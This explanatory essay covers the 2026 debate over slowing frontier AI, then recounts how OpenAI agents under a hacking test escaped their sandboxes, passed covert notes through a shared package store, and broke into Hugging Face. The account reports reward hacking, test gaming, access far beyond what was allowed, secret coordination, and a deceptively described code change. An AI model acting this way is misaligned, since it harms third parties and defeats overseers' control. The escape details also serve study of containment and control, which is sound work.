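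Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" the same day. *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Sam Altman also agreed, and said the subject had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) describes all three as calling for a global slowdown. That is stronger than what Amodei wrote, since he qualified the global part of his plan more heavily than the rest.

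Donald Trump's reply mattered most because the second step needs government support. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals* reported that Trump said the next day that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that wouldn't happen, and that "whoever wins AI wins". His administration later shifted its position slightly. In November, Amodei welcomed a US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents and a White House accord that recommended steps similar to his proposal for evaluators.

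The use of outside evaluators also tests the Race to the Top. Altman said in September that OpenAI would accept similar oversight. In October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This fits the pattern Amodei describes, in which one company adopts a practice and a competitor follows. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to reassure people after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so it is unclear how much Anthropic influenced its decision.

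### Who would set the pace

Some critics accept that unrestrained competition is dangerous but don't want the companies to decide how fast to go. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. A limit on everyone's progress tends to keep the leader in the lead, even if the leader proposes it sincerely. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse". Antitrust law generally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and a private agreement to improve AI more slowly could look very much like such an agreement.

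A law would avoid much of this difficulty because it would bind every company without requiring them to make a deal. In June Amodei proposed one modelled on aviation safety. Qualified third parties would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. In November he proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He also wanted states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care even if they complied with the new law.

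This is quite close to Hinton's proposal for a system like the approval of medicines. The main difference may be that Hinton puts the burden of proof on the developer, while Amodei's June proposal lets the government step in once an assessment has found unacceptable risk. When the evidence is unclear, which is likely with a new kind of system, Hinton's rule would keep the model off the market and Amodei's might let it through.

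### The China argument

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason he gives is that authoritarian states must not build it first. In January he argued that if companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on. By September he wanted those companies to slow down. The two positions are consistent only if the democracies are far enough ahead to give up some of their lead. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to hold China back. He wants the US to keep its export controls while it negotiates.

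The size of the lead matters because Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. If Chinese laboratories are less than a year behind, American companies can't slow down by that much and stay ahead, unless export controls also slow the Chinese laboratories or Beijing agrees to a limit. Amodei's second step would then depend on his third, although he says the steps needn't come strictly in order.

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". In *The Race to What?* (2026), he asks how a slight advantage in models would turn into military domination, when factories, energy and alliances matter too. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. His hardest question for Anthropic is why anyone should assume that the United States,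 even if it won the race, would still control AI powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant.

### Join the careful company, or slow everyone down?

Hinton asked Kennedy whether a person worried about safety should join the more careful company and hope it wins, or try to slow everything down. The question deserves an answer even though Amodei would object that winning is not the point of the Race to the Top, because a company at the frontier may well win whatever it intends.

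An invented example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that without the careful company, there is a 20% risk that superintelligence ends in catastrophe. If the company joins, it has a 30% chance of building superintelligence first, with a risk of only 10%. But its competitors now hurry, which raises the risk from theirs to 24%. The overall risk is

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 24% = 19.8%,

so the company has made the world very slightly safer. If the competitors' risk rises to 25% instead, the total is 20.5%, and the company should have stayed out. The two cases differ by one percentage point in a number that nobody knows how to measure.

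The company may have to hurry too. If its own risk is 12% and its competitors' is 24%, the total is 20.4%, again worse than if it had never joined. But if its competitors copy its safety methods and their risk falls from 24% to 21%, the total is 17.7%, a much larger improvement than in the first case. This influence on competitors is the strongest argument for the Race to the Top, because in this example a competitor wins 70% of the time. The calculation also leaves out when superintelligence arrives. A faster race leaves less time for safety research, and Hinton hopes to gain more time by slowing down.

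Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman developed a more general model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI turns out safe. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a competitor wins safely. The "enmity" e measures how much the team minds losing.

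Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the leader's advantage d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − d. Its expected payoff is then about s − d, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. It stays behind as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of d/e, up to the maximum of 1, without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its AI has only a 30% chance of being safe. Halving the enmity raises that chance to 60%.

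Amodei can cite this formula in support of export controls, because a longer lead lets the leader be more careful. But it also counts against starting a new frontier company, because a new team just behind the leader shortens the lead. In the model, extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. However, all the teams have the same attitude to safety, so the model doesn't include a company that would be careful even if that meant losing, as Anthropic must be for its argument to hold.

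The model also gives a reason to doubt Hinton's hope that rival countries will cooperate on making AI benevolent. As long as e is below 1, every team in the model would rather lose to a safe competitor than have a disaster, but they still cut corners on safety. A shared fear of catastrophe may therefore not be enough to make countries cooperate if each also badly wants to avoid losing.

The paper's most surprising result was that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. Evaluators who publish how capable a company's models are could therefore make the race more dangerous. But evaluators can also confirm how careful a company is being, and a company that can reliably show its caution could make agreements that the teams in the model cannot.

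### Purpose, money and the law

Hinton combined his June 2026 remark that Anthropic was "caught in a bind" with a legal claim. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes him as saying that companies "have a fiduciary duty to try and maximize the profits for shareholders", but that no law forbids them from wiping out human beings. He seems to have been thinking of large listed companies in general, since Anthropic had not yet sold shares to the public.

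The claim is wrong about Anthropic, which is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Directors who gave up profits to avoid a catastrophe would be acting within their duties.

But the law gives directors permission more than it puts pressure on them. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, not members of the public who fear the company's models. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Courts also give directors a lot of freedom in how they strike the balance, provided they are informed and have no personal interest in the decision. OpenAI's main business is a public benefit corporation too, so the legal form does little to explain why one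 company would be more careful than another.

Hinton's argument about money is stronger, and Amodei has said much the same. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote in January that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and called this "the trap" because such a prize makes it very hard for civilisation to restrain the technology at all. Anthropic needs a great deal of revenue to meet its infrastructure commitments. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it has done so on some occasions but not others. Shareholders can make such choices harder without suing, since a falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the value of employees' shares.

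### Those who want to slow down

Jacob Coxon tried the first of Hinton's two options before he rejected it. He spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. On 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that the post had 172 million views within days.

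Coxon also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than they do in private. He is well placed to report what his colleagues fear, but we can't tell from their fear how likely the outcome is. Some outside experts supported him. Two days later, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports.

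Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, urged others to leave too in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October. Bengio and Amodei both want to use the competition for talented people, but Amodei wants recruits to reward the most careful company by joining it, while Bengio wants them to refuse every frontier company. Bengio's approach could slow the whole field if enough people left. If only the most worried employees leave, the companies may hardly slow down, and they will have fewer people who object to taking risks.

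More than 1,000 people at frontier companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This is an unusual request for a chief executive to make of his own regulator, and it fits Amodei's view that no company can safely slow down alone.

Hinton and Bengio made a narrower request in a letter they signed with about 400 scientists on 13 October. According to Constantin, they want an international organisation to write rules for containing models that can hack, and to keep a record of failures. Containing a model means keeping it within the computers and networks its developers have allowed it to use. A company could follow such rules and still improve its models as fast as it liked, but the rules would directly address what happened at Hugging Face, where the agents escaped during testing. Hinton's other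 idea, approval before release, might not have helped there, because it doesn't control what a company runs in its own laboratory.

### Checking that a rival has slowed down

The usual objection to a pause is that nobody could verify it. Frontier training takes enormous numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so a government would struggle to hide the buildings, but it could hide what happens inside them much more easily. A data centre training a new model may look from outside like one answering customers' questions, and researchers can improve a model through better methods, without extra chips.

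This objection applies to Amodei's plan at least as much as to a full pause. Inspectors could enforce a ban on large training runs by checking for them. To enforce a speed limit, they would also have to judge how quickly the models were improving and whether the safety work had kept up. Embedded evaluators could do some of this at American companies, since they can read internal documents and talk to staff. An agreement with China would require each country to let inspectors trusted by the other into laboratories whose work has military value.

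Relying on the record of containment failures would require less trust in the developer, because when a model breaks into someone else's systems, the victim can report it even if the developer wants it kept secret.

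## Why sceptics discount these warnings

Hinton and Amodei both think the danger is real, though they disagree about how to handle it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most frontier models run on, puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%, as Hong (2026) reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Huang mainly attacks Hinton's record as a forecaster. Other sceptics question the AI companies' motives or think Hinton is wrong about the technology.

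### Hinton's record as a forecaster

On Ezra Klein's podcast on 23 September 2026, Huang said of Hinton that "all of his predictions have been wrong" and added, "Enough predictions," according to Constantin. Scribner (2026) reported in *Enough predictions* that Huang also called Hinton's estimate "not grounded on science" and said such talk might scare young people out of going to college.

Huang is right that the number didn't come from research. Hinton had told CNN in August that estimates like his were a "wild guess". But Huang's 0% has no more research behind it, and it is a much stronger claim because it rules the outcome out. Hinton made the comparison with a bus in his reply in the Guardian on 13 October. He also said that people used to treat predictions of rogue agents communicating among themselves as fantasy, but that all of it had since come true.

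Huang's word "all" is also unfair to Hinton's best-known bet, which was on neural networks. Nvidia has profited from that bet more than almost anyone. In 2012 Hinton and two students trained a record-breaking image-recognition network on two Nvidia graphics cards, and the result helped turn Nvidia from a maker of gaming hardware into an AI company.

Huang's best example is Hinton's forecast about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, Hinton said it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, and that "people should stop training radiologists now". He acknowledged that it might take ten years, a period that ended in November 2026, the month of his Channel 4 interview.

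Huang pointed out on Joe Rogan's podcast that the number of radiologists has since grown, according to OncoDaily's *Jensen Huang Delivers a Powerful, Hopeful Answer to Gloomy AI Job Forecasts*. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"* reports that AI has spread to nearly every part of the field, yet radiologists are still in short supply. Huang explains this by separating a job's tasks from its purpose. Reading images is a task, while the purpose is to diagnose and care for patients. 快科技's *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (2026) reports his view that faster reading has let hospitals treat more people, so they need more doctors.

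Hinton now largely agrees. In June 2026 he called it "a bad prediction" and gave two reasons, according to a transcript, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). The first was that demand for health care is elastic, so hospitals do more scans when each one costs less to read. For example, if AI cut the time a radiologist spends on each scan by 30% and the number of scans rose by half, hospitals would need 5% more hours of radiologists' work (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05). His second reason was that he knew little about the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't much like people and only interpreted scans.

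Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but says he was "way early". He no longer claims to know whether there will be fewer radiologists, since they also do other work, such as discussing treatment with patients.

Hinton has since applied the lesson about demand to call centres and reached a different conclusion. He expects AI to replace all the staff, since making it easier to complain doesn't make people complain about their bills more often. His interviewer wasn't convinced. People who work on AI for customer service say that it handles simple requests, such as resetting a password, and that staff now spend longer on the remaining calls. If so, call centres would be much like radiology, where AI took over a task without eliminating the job.

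Hinton's radiology mistake was mostly about hospitals and their staff. It is a good reason to distrust his dates, including his forecast of an AI Chernobyl by the end of 2027, and his guesses about how society will react, but a weaker reason to distrust what he says about neural networks. He has not always erred towards alarm, either. When he left Google in 2023, he told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

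### Who gains from the fear

Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, considers the warnings from Amodei and Altman self-serving, according to IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Blasts OpenAI and Anthropic Chiefs Over Doomsday Talk* (2026). The article appeared on 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown. A slowdown would protect the companies already in front. The warnings could also help to sell shares, because a company that calls its AI dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful. 新浪网's *《大空头》原型Burry* (2026) reported that Burry dismisses such talk as hype.

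The motive fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. Anthropic was preparing to go public, but OpenAI had just shelved its plan to list in 2026, so Altman had less reason to excite investors that month. Yann LeCun, who also thinks the warnings are wrong, disputes that they are good for business. He calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). The record demand for Anthropic's shares shows that the warnings didn't put buyers off, but not whether they attracted any.

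People usually answer Burry by pointing to those who have given up good jobs over these fears. Hinton left Google, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, and David Robinson left OpenAI. Hinton gave up less than the others, since he was 75 and told MIT Technology Review that he was also getting too old for detailed technical work. But he had nothing to sell, and he has kept warning for more than three years.

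These departures are good evidence that the people who left are sincerely afraid. They are much weaker evidence about Amodei and Altman, who stayed and stand to gain. A warning can be honest and also useful to the company that gives it. Coxon wrote that many executives sound calmer in public than in private. If he is right, the companies have been playing their fears down, which counts against Burry in one respect.

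LeCun explains sincere fear better by blaming effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has worried about AI for years and has many followers in the laboratories. He thinks their "paranoia" leads them to make poor decisions. This would explain why someone might resign over a danger that doesn't exist, but it doesn't show that the warnings are wrong. It also hardly explains Hinton's fear, since he came to his view late, after a career building the technology.

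The sceptics have interests too, so dismissing everyone with an interest would leave few people to listen to. Burry disclosed bets against Nvidia and another AI company, Palantir, in 2025. LeCun's new company is developing an alternative to language models. Huang sells chips that might go unsold in a slowdown, and Zvi Mowshowitz describes him as a chief executive "talking his agenda and book" in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*.

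Burry himself may think the danger is real. *L'investisseur Michael Burry affirme qu'il serait bénéfique pour l'humanité qu'un krach boursier* reports that he later said a stock market crash would be good for humanity if it kept OpenAI and Anthropic from going public. He added that it would be a lesser evil for those companies to waste billions than to create Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate people in the *Terminator* films. He may have been joking about Skynet.

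### LeCun on what the systems lack

Of the three men who shared the Turing Award, only LeCun isn't deeply worried. His technical objection deserves more attention than his remarks about motives. He thinks large language models are a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He left Meta to start AMI Labs, which works on "world models", systems meant to predict what will happen in their physical surroundings.

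Yann LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the recent cases of rogue agents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He said they got out because their sandboxes, the isolated environments where developers test them, were "leaky and horribly designed". On 12 October he told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction, according to iNews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026). He said today's AI isn't clever enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software, mostly replays knowledge people have already accumulated. He expects progress to come gradually, field by field, so that no superhuman system can suddenly appear.

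Hinton agrees with some of this. Ma quotes him as saying that AI systems' main concern at present is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". So neither he nor LeCun thinks that today's agents have drives like a person's. LeCun concludes that agents are safe if engineers set sensible goals and contain them well. Hinton worries that an agent can arrive at harmful subgoals by pursuing the goal people gave it.

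The UK AI Security Institute's test supports Hinton here. LeCun's description, "exactly what they've been asked to do", fits the task Claude Mythos 5 was given but is wrong about the method, because nobody asked the model to deceive the software project's maintainer.

LeCun's argument about sandboxes is stronger. Better isolation would prevent many such cases, and the letter that Hinton and Bengio signed in October asks for containment standards. But a sandbox has to contain an agent that is very good at finding software flaws, and LeCun accepts that software is one of the two fields where models go beyond what people already know. An agent could do great damage with that ability alone, even if it understood the physical world poorly.

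Recent results in mathematics also fit badly with LeCun's view that language models are a dead end. In May, an AI solved one of Erdős's problems using methods nobody had thought to apply to it. LeCun could answer that mathematics is unusual because a system can check its own work, and that dealing with the physical world will take a different approach.

His point that current AI is too weak to take over is probably right, and Hinton doesn't claim otherwise. They disagree about what future AI will be like. In Geneva, Hinton compared today's systems to a cute tiger cub, according to dig.watch.

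LeCun also said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets. Regulators must approve a new aircraft design before it carries passengers, so the comparison supports something close to Hinton's proposal. Even Huang told Klein that laboratories shouldn't release systems they can't control.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI may transform society. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it to electricity and the internet, and call it a tool that people can and should keep under control. They object to treating it as "akin to a separate species", as Hinton does when he speaks of alien beings. They don't think staying in control will require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Their essay still framed the debate in May 2026, when *The Big Question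 Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) set their view against those of AI's boosters and doomers. They are expanding the essay into a book.

Their case depends heavily on timing. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan separates inventing a method, such as a language model, from developing it into a product, such as a code editor, and from the product's diffusion, as people learn to use it and reorganise their work around it. Each stage has its own delays. A hospital, for example, can't replace its procedures whenever a better model comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects to unfold over decades, according to a course page from Aalborg University, which would give existing institutions time to adapt.

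In his prediction about radiologists, Hinton was more accurate about what the method could do than about what hospitals would do with it. Narayanan warns of the same gap between capability and use when he says that testing a model does not show whether a product is useful.

Another piece of evidence now looks weaker. Narayanan pointed out in 2025 that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users used its reasoning models on a given day, about a year after such models first came out, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. He took this as evidence that people change their habits slowly. But in the statement that gave this figure, Altman also said the share had risen to 7% within days of the release of GPT-5, which could switch to reasoning automatically. Users don't have to learn much when a company can change a product for all of them at once.

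A larger problem is that slow adoption protects people only from dangers that come with widespread use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, so the break-in did not depend on customers adopting anything. If the main danger comes from models that developers run in their own laboratories, it can grow as fast as the models improve.

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to the essay's reasoning. She accepts that the effects may arrive gradually, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology, because gradual change can still lead to something new. She thinks some of the essay's policy advice may be right anyway, though for nearly the opposite reasons.

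Institutions do adapt, but often late. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, but US federal law did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968. Many people died because of that delay, though car crashes never threatened the government's ability to pass the law.

### Where the facts would decide it

Hinton expects more capable agents to keep finding harmful ways to reach harmless goals. Amodei thinks careful training and inspection can prevent much of that, while LeCun thinks better sandboxes would be enough. Better evidence could settle some of this disagreement. Hinton's case would be weaker if stronger models behaved well in situations they did not recognise as tests, and LeCun's would be weaker if those models broke out of well-built sandboxes.

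They also disagree about how fast AI will improve once it does much of the research. Amodei thinks the acceleration has begun. LeCun expects gradual progress, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect at least its effects to be gradual. If they are right, governments may be able to learn from a series of smaller accidents, though Hinton doubts they would get that chance with a superintelligent system.

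## What OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it the first publicly known case of AI agents devising and carrying out such an attack themselves. LeCun blames badly designed sandboxes when agents go astray, Hinton blames the subgoals they adopt, and either could cite this incident as support.

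### Notes in the package store

The trouble began two months earlier, during training on tasks unrelated to hacking. OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, many of which have no internet connection. Because those sandboxes couldn't download software from the internet, OpenAI let agents install it from Artifactory, JFrog's storage service for software packages. Many agents shared the same Artifactory service and login.

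On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't access. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, but it left a file there. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database file and left a note in Artifactory to ask whether anyone had it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began adding their own. By 26 May, partly with the help of these messages, agents had found a flaw in Artifactory that gave them internet access.

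A team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time. The people who later led the security response did not know about the message board or why it mattered.

Meanwhile, training was rewarding similar behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and got a high score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that complex cheating of this kind became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that later led the attack. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as agents passing each other data, also rose. OpenAI thinks the communication grew out of legitimate training in which agents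 work together through an approved tool.

### A test with impossible tasks

The hacking test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks created by outside researchers. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and told that any other method would fail.

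OpenAI switched off several safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It used versions of the models that refused fewer hacking requests, and it did not run the classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous hacking in its products. It also left out the standing instructions that tell its products to stay within bounds, and the second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. No automated monitor checked the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, although OpenAI already had such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding work. A test of hacking ability needs a model that is willing to hack, but the model can still be monitored during the test.

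No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and ExploitGym's creators think that 30 to 40% of the programs may be impossible to attack through the specified flaw. OpenAI gave some agents far more room to reason than its customers get, and they rarely gave up. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

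(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

### OpenAI's first response

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gave themselves administrator rights over Artifactory. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. But the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

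It ran for another week, until the agents' heavy use brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found an account the agents had created and other signs that the agents controlled the service. The responders took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it, blocked the flaws they knew about and reported the main one to JFrog. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

The rebuild wiped the message board but left the models unchanged. The main one, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, was a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Part of its training took place while the first message board and the internet access were available. On 8 July its agents found another way onto the internet and set up a new board.

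### Why the agents went to Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents were trying to do. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

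Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any task. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Knowing exactly how the scorer worked would help them make a cheated answer look honest. They expected Hugging Face to hold records of other models' attempts at ExploitGym, which might contain clues.

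Early accounts gave a simpler motive. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the models were trying to get the test's solutions, and Hugging Face thought so too. But Wijk and colleagues found that understanding the scorer seemed to be a stronger motive, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. The break-in could not have improved their scores.

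### The intrusion of 9 to 13 July

On 9 July an agent took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open on the internet. The agents used it as a base for the rest of the attack. The next day one agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins that people had accidentally exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on the board.

Early on 11 July an agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private information, including credentials. By that afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that 7,677 of the actions Hugging Face later reconstructed, or 44%, took place on 11 July. On 12 July the agents got into the company's private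 network, and by early on 13 July they were copying its source code. Hugging Face cut off their access later that day.

The agents divided the work among themselves. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received work that originated with it. An agent could ask the others to pause while it prepared a step, but they didn't always cooperate well. One complained on the board that others were blocking its work and had ignored its requests to pause.

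These agents couldn't pool what they learned by averaging changes to their weights, as copies of a model do in training. They had to write messages to each other, as people do. Even so, they achieved things together that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

### Disclosure and admission

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack, but that it didn't know which model the agents ran on. It also reported the attack to law enforcement.

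Hugging Face's investigators wanted AI to help them read the attackers' logs, but the commercial models they tried first refused, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone launching one. noze names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights are public. Hinton warns against publishing weights, but here a model with public weights helped the victim, and the attackers came from a closed laboratory that had switched off the safeguards itself.

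On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's agents were still at work inside OpenAI's own network. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a group of its research machines and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. An alert that day led OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym runs. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face shut the agents out.

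Hugging Face found the attack before OpenAI did, but couldn't tell whose agents were responsible. Its investigation had turned up a clue, the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service. A better-hidden attack might have been much harder to trace.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for the details of the hack and for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs.

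The independent report has important limits. OpenAI set its scope and could remove confidential information, although the researchers say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. The period they studied officially began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later, and Fortune (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded the training in which the behaviour developed and OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI for information about both. The transcripts were far too long for the three researchers to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They said they could not rule out that it had misled them.

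### What the numbers count

About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's count, which treats each run of a model on one task as an agent. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts this count with early reports, which made it sound as if one or two agents had attacked. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the message board, including those that took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were runs of Internal Model 1, and the rest were runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

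Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, such as commands, from between 9 and 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes this figure from the company's timeline. It includes steps the agents took elsewhere to prepare the attack, and leaves out any that investigators couldn't recover. METR's figure of more than 70,000 covers messages and files on the board, many of which had nothing to do with Hugging Face. The campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half.

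OpenAI says that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production "workers", the server processes that handle datasets. One machine can run several workers. noze's figure of eleven is the number of machines on which the agents had set up a group of programs that restarted themselves.

### The damage

The agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, private network, source code and staff messaging system. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that one stored object contained 136 keys, and that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 other operations on its credential stores. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories.

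Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, but it found no access to other customer content. It first said these datasets held answers to the tests, but later said only that their names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related test. The agents also read records of customers' searches. Some private data left the company's control. Agents copied a 731 MB CyberGym file from a user's account, and a GPT-5.6 Sol agent put a few rows of a private dataset into a public one.

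Hugging Face found no tampering with its customers' public models, datasets or applications. The agents read one of the company's internal databases but did not write to it, and network records showed no bulk copying from it. They came closest to altering the company's software on 13 July, when an agent changed a private code repository and submitted the change as a draft. Someone closed the draft before it became part of any product. Wijk and colleagues say the agent gave the change a false, innocent-sounding description.

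The lasting harm seems small given how much access the agents had, partly because they were looking for something quite specific. Anyone who wanted to damage Hugging Face or its customers could have done far more with the same credentials.

### Bad goals or a bad test

Many commentators see the incident mainly as a badly run test. Dubach points out that people chose the goal, the tools and the permissions, and argues that a network rule can enforce a boundary, while a prompt is only a request that the model respect it. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* says that "containers don't contain", referring to a common way of isolating programs that share a machine.

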